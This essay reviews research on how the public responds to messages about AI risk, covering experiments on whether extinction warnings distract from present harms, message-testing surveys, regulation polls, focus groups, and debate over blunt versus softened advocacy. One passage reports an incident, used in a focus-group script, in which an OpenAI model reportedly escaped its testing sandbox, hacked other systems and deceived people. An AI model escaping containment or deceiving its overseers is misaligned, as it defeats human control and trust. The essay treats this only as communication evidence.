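In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present problems such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

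Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated whether AI was capable of causing them. In the second, they rated how likely they were within ten years and how big their impact would be if they happened. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 and could be due to chance. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

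| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
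| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, researchers treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, about three (69 × 0.05) would pass the test by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

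Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the distraction claim, though only one of the six is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, fits the claim but narrowly misses statistical significance. The fall is less than 5 per cent of the length of the scale, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. However, half of the people in the second experiment were British and nobody in the third was, so British readers may react differently.

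This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people much less concerned about bias or misinformation, but it is weaker evidence about their priorities. If concern about extinction rises while concern about bias stays the same, bias becomes less of a priority relative to extinction, and someone who writes only one letter to her representative this year might now write about extinction. In some experiments, the researchers also collected rankings and asked people to sign a petition, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the three ratings.

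People in the study rated immediate harms from AI as much more likely than existential ones, as one would expect of harms that have already happened, but they expected the two kinds to have about the same impact. This is a weaker contrast than the one in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, which quotes Fabrizio Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks.

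Other surveys suggest that most people don't see the two concerns as rivals. In its 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities asked about 2,800 American adults how far they agreed with several statements about AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. Half saw a statement expressing concern about problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, and their average agreement was 1.4. The other half saw a version that put these problems ahead of more speculative dangers, and their average was 1.0. People who agreed with either version were also more likely to agree that AI poses significant danger. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) similarly found that people who feared AI might become uncontrollable were more concerned about misinformation and weak regulation. These correlations count against the idea that each worry crowds out the other, but they don't show that one causes the other, since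 some people may just be anxious about technology in general.

### Whose attention?

The distraction claim is strongest when applied to politicians and editors. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords thought that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

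Parliaments can pass only so many laws in a year, and newspapers have limited space on their front pages. If a minister has time for only one bill on AI and uses it to regulate systems that don't exist yet, companies can go on selling biased hiring software, even if voters are as worried about bias as ever. The companies may well prefer this, because a rule about future superintelligence costs them less today than a rule about their current products.

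Hoes and Gilardi's study doesn't test this version of the claim. They asked members of the public for their opinions just after showing them five headlines, and didn't study how politicians, officials or editors decide what to work on. Their results are only indirectly relevant, because politicians sometimes respond to voters' worries.

Government actions are mixed evidence for the critics' argument. The British government devoted most of its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to extreme risks, but the executive order President Biden had signed a few days earlier also dealt with bias, privacy and jobs. The British institute gave up work on bias when it became the AI Security Institute, which fits the critics' argument better, though the minister said other programmes would take over that work. Nobody knows what either government would have done without the warnings of extinction.

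Lennard's own example is awkward for her argument. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, reports that more than 800 American community groups oppose data centres, and that the number more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. By then, researchers and executives had been publicly warning of extinction for almost three years. The opposition might have grown even faster without those warnings, but they can't have distracted people much from data centres.

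### Choosing the best and worst of four

The main evidence that extinction is a poor message comes from a test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. The team surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition, and the one least likely to.

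Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to reject the other three themes, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked worst or second worst in most groups but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

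Maximum difference scaling asks each person to pick the best and worst message from a set, which avoids the problem that some people rate everything more generously than others. A message's score is the number of times people choose it as best, minus the number of times they choose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appears. Suppose three voters see the same four messages, about jobs, children, extinction and weapons. Two choose jobs as best and one chooses children, while two choose extinction as worst and one chooses weapons. Each message appeared three times, so jobs scores 2/3 = +0.67 and extinction scores −2/3 = −0.67.

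In the real survey, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages. The 18 messages therefore appeared 63,780 times in total, or about 3,540 times each. A message chosen as best 500 times and as worst 1,200 times would have scored (500 − 1,200) / 3,540, or about −0.20.

### What a relative score leaves out

A message with a negative score can still persuade people. The next table adds two imaginary sets of facts to the three-voter example. Each set shows how much a message would raise the average voter's chance of signing a petition.

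| Message | Best | Worst | Score | Effect if all four messages work | Effect if hardly any do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 2 | 0 | +0.67 | +12 points | +1 point |
| Children | 1 | 0 | +0.33 | +11 points | 0 |
| Weapons | 0 | 1 | −0.33 | +10 points | −1 point |
| Extinction | 0 | 2 | −0.67 | +9 points | −5 points |

The voters' choices, and so the scores, could be the same in either case. In the first, an advocate who talks about extinction gets three-quarters of the benefit of the best message, while in the second she does harm. Researchers would need a control group that saw no message to tell the two cases apart.

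The scores must also average zero, because every question produces one "best" and one "worst". Even if all 18 messages had been excellent, some would still have scored below zero. The scores are good evidence that existential risk is less appealing than the alternatives tested, but Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they conclude from them that it is "not an effective theme".

A poll in which people rated each reason separately gave a very different impression. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023. It asked whether six risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Possible extinction and the danger that AI might become impossible to control tied for first, with 66 per cent each. But the lowest of the six got 61 per cent, so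 people found all of the reasons about equally good. If they had been forced to choose the best and worst reasons, one of the six would still have come last.

The two surveys also asked about different things, and someone can accept a reason not to build something without being moved to phone their representative. People in the Seismic test only predicted what they would do. In focus groups, the same researchers found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a reason to be cautious about both the winning and losing themes.

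Each theme's score also depended on only three sentences. Mental health did badly largely because of one of them, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that sentence, the theme's average score was zero. Better sentences might have raised the score for extinction too, though jobs and children did well under several styles of message, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the phrasing.

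### Why might extinction be a weak message?

One of the three psychological explanations that Trippenbach and colleagues offer is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message or clinging to what they already believe. A blunt warning such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would therefore get people's attention and then lose it. But weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, and that theme did better than inequality or mental health. The theme of children, which made people in the focus groups think of teenagers who had killed themselves, was one of the strongest. If thoughts of death were the main obstacle, both themes should have done badly. The general research on fear appeals, described earlier, also doesn't suggest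 that frightening people usually fails.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. This bias is well established, even among educated people, and it could make forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself sound absurd. But it can explain only why people don't believe in the danger, and many people who do believe in it still don't make it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, which Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. (The headline's "don't care" is too strong. They might care a great deal but feel helpless,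 or be struggling to pay for healthcare.)

The remaining explanation is that nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect). This fits the success of messages about jobs. But people don't always act on what they remember, and self-interest alone doesn't explain the results of the Seismic test. People over 65 responded especially strongly to messages about jobs, although most of them have retired, and people without children ranked the theme of children second. They may have been thinking about their grandchildren or their neighbours. Perhaps a message's success depends on whether people can picture somebody coming to harm.

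*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which the choice of victims in a story about AI affected readers' concern only by changing how vivid they found the story. The post says that stories about identifiable victims seemed less vivid than stories about groups, but it presents this as agreeing with earlier research in which single victims move people more. It is therefore hard to know what advice to draw from the experiment.

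The Seismic paper calls its use of these theories "inferential" and says that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI. The explanation based on personal experience seems the most promising, but the survey gives little reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that people think losing their job is more likely than the end of the world.

### A British trial and an evening at Harvard

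*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also reports a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab, a research group, carried out in Britain in March 2026. The group measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index running up to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

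A signature is better evidence than a person's prediction about themselves, but the post doesn't give the number of people who signed after reading about each harm. The index also has the same problem as the Seismic scores. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers set the scale by the most successful theme. If so, extinction's score of 14 shows how it compares with the environment but not whether it influenced anyone.

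Messages about jobs did best in the American test but only moderately well in the British one. (Seismic didn't test messages about the environment.) Extinction came last in both tests, even though they used different methods in different countries. It therefore probably motivates fewer people to act than more familiar harms do, at least when people get only a short message.

The post also cites the size of protests as evidence. About 300 people attended what it calls the biggest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns about extinction, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. This is a poor comparison, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching through London. People also have an obvious reason to oppose a data centre near their homes, whatever they think of AI.

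A longer message seems to have had more effect on belief. In March 2026 about 180 people heard Soares argue at Harvard that advanced AI threatened human survival. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies could proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. Among the 15 who had known a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered theirs.

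There was no control group, but the two surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside events can't explain much of the change. Politeness might, because the audience had just spent the evening with a speaker who clearly hoped to persuade them and then co-wrote the paper. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people recoil from the whole subject.

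The Harvard survey also shows how much depends on the audience. Kestin and Soares asked people whether they agreed with a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. It called for making the prevention of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Several other surveys have used the same sentence.

| Who answered | Share who agreed |
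|---|---|
| General US population, surveyed by Rethink Priorities | 59% |
| 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% |
| Soares's audience before the event | 93% |
| Soares's audience after the event | 96% |

The words were identical, so the differences must come from who answered, when they answered and how the survey presented the answers. These differences are larger than most of the wording effects described in earlier sections. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 26 per cent in its own survey who disagreed. The most common reason, which 36 per cent of them gave, was that other priorities, especially climate change, were more important. These respondents were objecting to the comparison as much as to the claim that AI is dangerous.

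### Polls about safety rules

People can support safety rules without marching or worrying much about extinction. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent. The institute's *New Polling* found a similar margin, 81 to 6 per cent, in states with competitive Senate races. In the June survey, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans.

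The institute calls itself independent, but it wrote its own questions, and the title of its report strongly suggests which answers it favored. It notes that YouGov repeated some of its earlier questions in 2023 and got similar results. This is reassuring about the sample, but it couldn't reveal a slant in the questions, because YouGov used the same wording.

Some of the questions were easier to agree with than others. Respondents were asked whether they agreed with a statement about the off switch, which mentioned no drawbacks. Few people are likely to want a powerful machine that nobody can turn off. The choice between standards and no regulation was harder, but the description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative left users responsible for anything illegal.

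The institute says that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent "depending on how the question is framed". But the questions differed in policy as well as wording. The lowest figure is for national security testing and the highest is for mandatory standards, and some voters may want one and not the other.

A cleaner comparison shows that support for banning data centres locally depended on the alternative. The description of the ban did not change, but 57 per cent of voters wanted it when the alternative was to allow data centres with no rules specific to AI, and 38 per cent wanted it when the alternative was to allow them with safeguards.

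Support for halting AI development shows a similar pattern across polls.

| Poll | What people could choose | Share in favour of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% |
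| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, or one of three other options | 30% |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent chose to slow AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A campaigner for a pause could truthfully say that nearly two-thirds of Americans agree with her, and an opponent that only a fifth do. Both figures come from organisations that favour regulation, so the sponsors' interests don't explain the gap. Most people seem to want something done about AI, and will accept a ban if the only alternative is to do nothing.

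Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A warning about a terrorist using an AI system may therefore convince more people than a warning about the system acting alone, although both could describe an existential risk.

### Words and events

An experiment run on a single day can isolate the effect of wording because everyone has seen the same news. A poll that repeats one question for years keeps the wording constant, so any real change in the answers comes from something else, such as news or people's own experience of AI. Since 2023, Rethink Priorities has asked Americans the same question about how much they worry about AI. It estimates that 57 to 59 per cent would report more worry in early 2025 than in spring 2023, where 50 per cent would mean no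 change. Comparing early 2025 with mid-2024 gives only 51 per cent, so worry rose modestly and then nearly levelled off.

Accounts of what people think about extinction in particular are harder to reconcile. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 per cent, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that it fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Both cite the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey. They may rely on different survey questions, in which case the supposed fall could be an effect of wording.

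The Seismic paper also uses Google searches as evidence about messages. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but hardly changed at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself. The researchers take this as a sign that such stories engage people more than warnings of extinction do. That may be right, but they are comparing a death with a statement. The death gave reporters a family and a lawsuit to cover and something new to write about, which the 2023 statement could not have done however it was worded.

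Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides the most interesting evidence on how words and events work together, though it is also some of the least rigorous. It describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while listening to a script to show their reactions from moment to moment. This script began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with six proposals for government action.

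In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, the reason the script gave for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round in August, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox" (a closed environment for testing), hacked others and used deception. Engagious replaced the mention of the three executives with this story. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and says that many participants were horrified and that warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering.

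The published summary omits the number of participants, their dial scores and the name of any client, though it labels the cautious script "pro-safety" and the optimistic one the "opposition" script. There was no control group. Between the rounds, Engagious also replaced the claim that AI was making people "dumber" with one that AI was "dehumanizing", and openly admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Either of these changes might have helped.

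Even if the executives and the incident account for the whole difference, it has two possible explanations. Conservatives may have distrusted the three executives, so that removing them was enough, or the incident may have supplied missing evidence. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to four scripts: one with the executives, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither. If the script with neither did as well as the one with the incident, the difference came from removing the executives.

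Participants in the first round supported the six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates who only want those policies may therefore not need to convince anyone that extinction is possible. Conservatives in both rounds were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy.

Most people in the August groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face incident before they arrived, even though it had been in the news, so the event alone had not changed their minds. They reacted when somebody described it in a way they could easily understand.

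## Should advocates change their words to be better received?

Engagious rewrote its script after the first round of focus groups and got a better response in the second. Most campaigners would call that good practice. Some of the people who most fear extinction from AI doubt its value, because they think advocates have been softening their words for years and have achieved little by it.

The case for adjusting one's words has four premises:

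1. Wording affects how an audience receives a message.
2. Audiences respond better to milder or more familiar words.
3. A better response leads to support for the measures that are needed.
4. The gain is larger than the cost to clarity and trust.

Wording does affect how a message is received, but the effect is often small. For example, different terms for climate change barely altered support for climate policy. Changing the subject of a message, say from extinction to jobs, seems to matter more than changing a term. But it is also harder to do candidly, so it may do more damage to trust.

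### Weirdness points

Effective altruists often discuss the second premise in terms of "weirdness points". In *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* (2014), Peter Wildeford, who then went by Peter Hurford, compared weirdness to a currency in limited supply. He argued that people take strange opinions less seriously, and that one strange opinion makes them doubt a speaker's other opinions too. Someone who asks her friends to go vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen, support open borders and give half their income to MIRI will probably fail at all four, and might do better to pick one.

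Most of his advice was about how many odd ideas to raise at once, with very little about what to call them. He suggested dressing conventionally and backing more ordinary policies that were almost as good. He also wondered whether effective altruists should leave AI risk to MIRI and not talk about it much elsewhere. He was sceptical of his own evidence and asked for market research. He later co-founded Rethink Priorities, which carried out such research.

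Readers questioned whether the supply of points is fixed. In 1958, the psychologist Edwin Hollander had described a similar idea, "idiosyncrasy credit", which members of a group earn by being competent and following its customs, and can later use up by breaking them. On that account, an advocate can earn more points. The effect of an oddity also depends on the audience. One commenter who sometimes wore a dress said that it won him points with progressives, the people most likely to listen to him anyway. Another thought that a strange belief can help an advocate reach others who share it, since a vegan may listen more closely to another vegan's views on charity.

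The idea had a harmful effect that Wildeford probably didn't intend. One newcomer to effective altruism, who was already afraid of being disliked, came to feel that every odd thing they did made the world worse. This is a reason to apply the advice to public campaigns and not to people's personalities.

### Do milder words work better?

Advocates can't always follow advice to use terms that are both mild and familiar. For example, "longtermism" is mild but unfamiliar, and people liked it less than the other terms in the surveys, while the more familiar "human extinction" is not mild.

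In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online material for his book with Yudkowsky, Soares says frank conversation about superintelligence gets a far better reception than talk of deepfakes or other substitutes. He describes a dinner where guests who were worried about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about AI improving itself and wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

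The official's reply shows that at least one politician already took the danger more seriously than the people trying not to alarm him expected. But Soares acknowledges that some people think officials at such dinners just say what their supporters want to hear. The surveys favour caution, since extinction was the least motivating theme in both the Seismic test and the British trial. The anecdote and the surveys could both be right, because the official had time to discuss the subject with people who knew it well, while survey respondents read a sentence or two.

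Soares also thinks delivery matters. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he says listeners pick up on shame, so an advocate who sounds embarrassed teaches them to find the idea embarrassing. One reader who disagreed with him about much else accepted this, but pointed out that an advocate could confidently say the threat is real and society should do more about it, without saying "everyone dies".

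A blunt warning can still be delivered badly. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) complains that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic announced the possible death of all humans as if sharing a fun fact, while another researcher buried a similar warning under dry qualifications. He thinks protesters with "AI will kill us all" posters at least made the point clearly.

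### MIRI's decision to be blunt

MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy on 29 May 2024, after moving its priorities from technical research to policy and communications. Its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Gretta Duleba, who managed its communications, wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and save up "status and credibility points". She declined, and MIRI gave three reasons:

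- Many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private.
- Audiences were numb to politics as usual and knew when someone was manipulating them.
- A worldwide shutdown was such a big demand that only the full message could motivate it.

The first reason justifies some organisations being blunt, but not all of them. If everyone followed MIRI, nobody would be left to build coalitions. In his essay on courage, Soares went further and urged more people to speak out, including those who work in AI policy.

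The third reason is that a better-received message may not lead to the necessary measures. Suppose a mild message persuades 30 of 100 legislators to require safety reports and none to support a worldwide halt, while a blunt message persuades 15 to require reports and 10 to support a halt. Someone who thinks reports would prevent most of the danger should prefer the mild message, while someone who thinks only a halt would help should prefer the blunt one, even though it persuades fewer people. Much of the disagreement about wording is therefore about how dangerous AI is and what would make it safe, which message tests can't settle.

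The premise seems fairly sound for modest measures, since people in the Engagious groups supported specific safety proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The premise seems much weaker for a halt, because someone who fears for her job might want retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Advocates have also drawn opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that, as Soares describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who helped draft it concluded that it was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares had wanted the bill to include stronger powers and mention extinction openly. He concluded that politicians had mistaken it for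 ordinary business regulation, and that asking for annual reports looked "fishy" if its supporters really thought everyone might die. He admitted that the evidence fitted both views.

A commenter on Soares's LessWrong post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the weak one surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he remembered expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said this could be hindsight. He comes close to conceding that milder bills are easier to pass, but objects that passing them may not achieve much.

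Being blunt is also easier for people who are sure. Another commenter, speaking for those who put the risk at about 25 per cent, said he couldn't honestly announce that "this is ridiculous and should stop", because a movement to stop AI might make many possible futures worse. He drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who had confidently argued that the Shah's regime should end, without knowing what would replace it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander writes that he asked MIRI what it could offer a funder that better-connected groups couldn't. It answered "moral clarity", whereas he and most others in AI safety were uncertain and confused. An uncertain person who copied MIRI's tone would misstate her views just as much as a frightened person who sounded calm.

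### How people received the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. The LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reported that it ranked seventh on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth on the hardcover nonfiction list. One reader found this puzzling because the book had few Amazon reviews. The ranking is weak evidence that the title attracted new readers, since Soares had asked people who already shared his concerns to order early so that the book would reach the lists.

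Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were mixed. The *Guardian* made it book of the day, and *The New Yorker* put it among the best books of the year so far. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that the authors were sincere but wrong, and Gary Marcus wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that things were worrying but "not nearly as worrying" as the authors suggested. These critics mostly objected to the argument, and a gentler title wouldn't have resolved their objections.

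Some readers reacted to the title. Jeremy Williams (2026), in *Book review*, called it hyperbolic and said the book hadn't been on his reading list. A commenter on *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought the title made people check whether cranks had written the book, so praise from respectable readers mattered more than usual. The German journalist Linß (2026), in *Maschine gegen Mensch*, wrote that the prospect of extinction sounds alarmist to many people but the authors explain their fear plausibly.

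Soares was more impressed by the response before publication. He and his colleagues had asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. This is a high rate for a book with such a thesis, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that serious people won't listen to talk of extinction. He also reported that few of the celebrities he wrote to without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some of those officials praised the book in private, which suggests that they thought endorsing it publicly would harm them.

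The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but wanted prudent steps against the worst case. A blunt message can therefore win support from someone who doesn't fully believe it.

None of this isolates the effect of the title. The American edition is subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* and the British edition has the milder *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for a comparison of sales to show the subtitle's effect. The publisher could have learned more by showing each online shopper one of two covers at random.

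### Four ways to adjust a message

People who argue about "watering down" a message often treat four different acts as one. Suppose an advocate wants a law on AI mainly because she expects AI to cause extinction, and she is speaking to a committee that deals with crime.

- **Choosing clearer words.** She says "everyone could die" instead of "existential catastrophe".
- **Choosing which true reason to stress.** She spends most of her time on cyber-attacks, which also worry her, and mentions extinction briefly.
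- **Leaving out her main reason.** She talks only about cyber-attacks and hopes nobody asks what else is on her mind.
- **Misstating her main reason.** She tells the committee that cyber-attacks are her chief concern.

Clearer words usually have no downside, and they can make a message more or less alarming. Stressing one reason is emphasis framing, which every speaker has to do because nobody can say everything at once. But suppose an advocate stresses cyber-attacks when she asks a committee to support a law, though her main reason is something else. This becomes a problem if the committee would have judged the law or her differently had it known her main reason. A useful check is whether she would give that reason if asked, and whether a curious listener could easily find it on her website. If she misstates it, she is lying, even if everything she says about cyber-attacks is true.

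A group that expects extinction but campaigns only on jobs is leaving out its main reason. This is fairly defensible if the law it wants really would protect jobs, because people who sign a petition to protect jobs get what they signed for, and allies often want the same law for different reasons. The defence fails when protecting jobs and preventing extinction call for different policies. If the group has to choose between a retraining scheme and a limit on computing power, it will choose the limit, and donors who gave money to save jobs will have funded something else. Its arguments may also look strange, because limiting the computing power of the largest AI systems is an odd way to help people who are losing their jobs to existing ones. The group could avoid most of these problems by saying on its website that it also fears extinction, even if it still emphasises jobs.

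An organisation that drops a movement's name but keeps its funders and aims has done less wrong, if it has done any. Its name doesn't have to identify its associates, and many people who work on these problems don't consider themselves effective altruists. It should be judged by what it says about the change. Open Philanthropy said that its renamed AI programme would go on ranking proposals as before, so readers of the announcement had no reason to think its aims had changed. An organisation that stopped publishing its list of funders when it changed its name would be hiding something that many people consider relevant, and it would be lying if it told a reporter that it had no links to the movement.

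A writer who says "global catastrophic risk" when she means extinction can mislead readers, though she may not intend to and her words are true, since extinction is a global catastrophe. Suppose she writes that there is a 10 per cent chance of a global catastrophe this century. A reader who imagines a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity will think of 80 million expected deaths (10 per cent of 800 million), when the writer means 800 million (10 per cent of 8 billion), as well as the loss of all future generations. The milder term is a poor choice here because it makes her claim less clear. She could write "global catastrophic risks, above all extinction" and lose very little.

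### Public relations and reputation

It is easier for advocates to decide which changes of wording they will accept before a controversy than during one. *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not* (Salamon, 2021) draws a distinction that might help. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, describes managing public relations as guessing which words might upset people, especially in the media, and avoiding them. Protecting a reputation means keeping to a fixed standard and letting people see that you do. A family known for always paying its debts can tell whether it has paid them, but someone trying not to upset anybody can never be sure she has succeeded, so she may end up saying nothing.

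An advocate's fixed standard could be "we always tell people what worries us most". It would allow a change of name, a clearer slogan or a speech about cyber-attacks, but not the petition about jobs from a group that never mentions extinction. In a later comment, Salamon said she wanted a community whose members say what they think is true and look after the parts of their reputation they actually care about.

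One reader agreed that these were two different procedures but wasn't convinced that "reputation" and "PR" were the best names for them. The distinction also works less well for some people, such as a candidate for office, who can't ignore what upsets voters because upsetting them could lose her the election. And a fixed standard can be a bad one. Salamon herself gives the example of gentlemen who fought duels for their honour.

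Part of her complaint is about imagined reactions, which a survey can check. The Centre for Effective Altruism had expected more criticism of its name than American students gave when surveyed. Testing a message may therefore make an organisation less timid.

### Did longtermists hide the strange parts?

In August 2022, while MacAskill was promoting *What We Owe the Future*, Émile Torres argued in Salon's *Selling "longtermism"* that the longtermist movement put so much effort into marketing that readers should be wary of how it presented itself to the public.

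Torres's first example is the definition of longtermism. In 2019 MacAskill considered two versions. Under the weaker one, people should be particularly concerned with making the long run go well, and under the stronger one, they should care about long-run outcomes most. He thought the stronger was probably right but chose the weaker, partly because it appealed to more of the public and policymakers, and because he thought it would achieve most of what longtermists wanted.

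MacAskill explained all this on a public forum, so it is a poor example of concealment, and it is reasonable to define a movement by a view that more people share. But Torres has a point about people who never read the forum. Those who accept that the future is one important priority might be surprised to learn that a leading advocate thinks it is probably *the* priority, which affects how much he would give up for it.

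The second example is digital people, conscious beings who would live in computer simulations. In a 2021 paper, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves considered a future with about 10^45 of them in the Milky Way. MacAskill's book doesn't discuss such populations. When a Reddit user asked whether it did, he said he thought the topic was really important but he hadn't had space for it. Torres guessed that he had really left it out because it might sound "too crazy-weird" to the public, a phrase from the user's question.

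Only MacAskill can know his motive, but his case for longtermism doesn't have to rest mainly on digital people. At roughly today's rate of 130 million births a year, another million years would bring 130 trillion ordinary human beings. For a reader who finds that number persuasive, the argument is complete without digital people. The book's readers might still judge the movement differently if they knew that some of its members hope for a galaxy full of simulated minds, a future those readers might not want.

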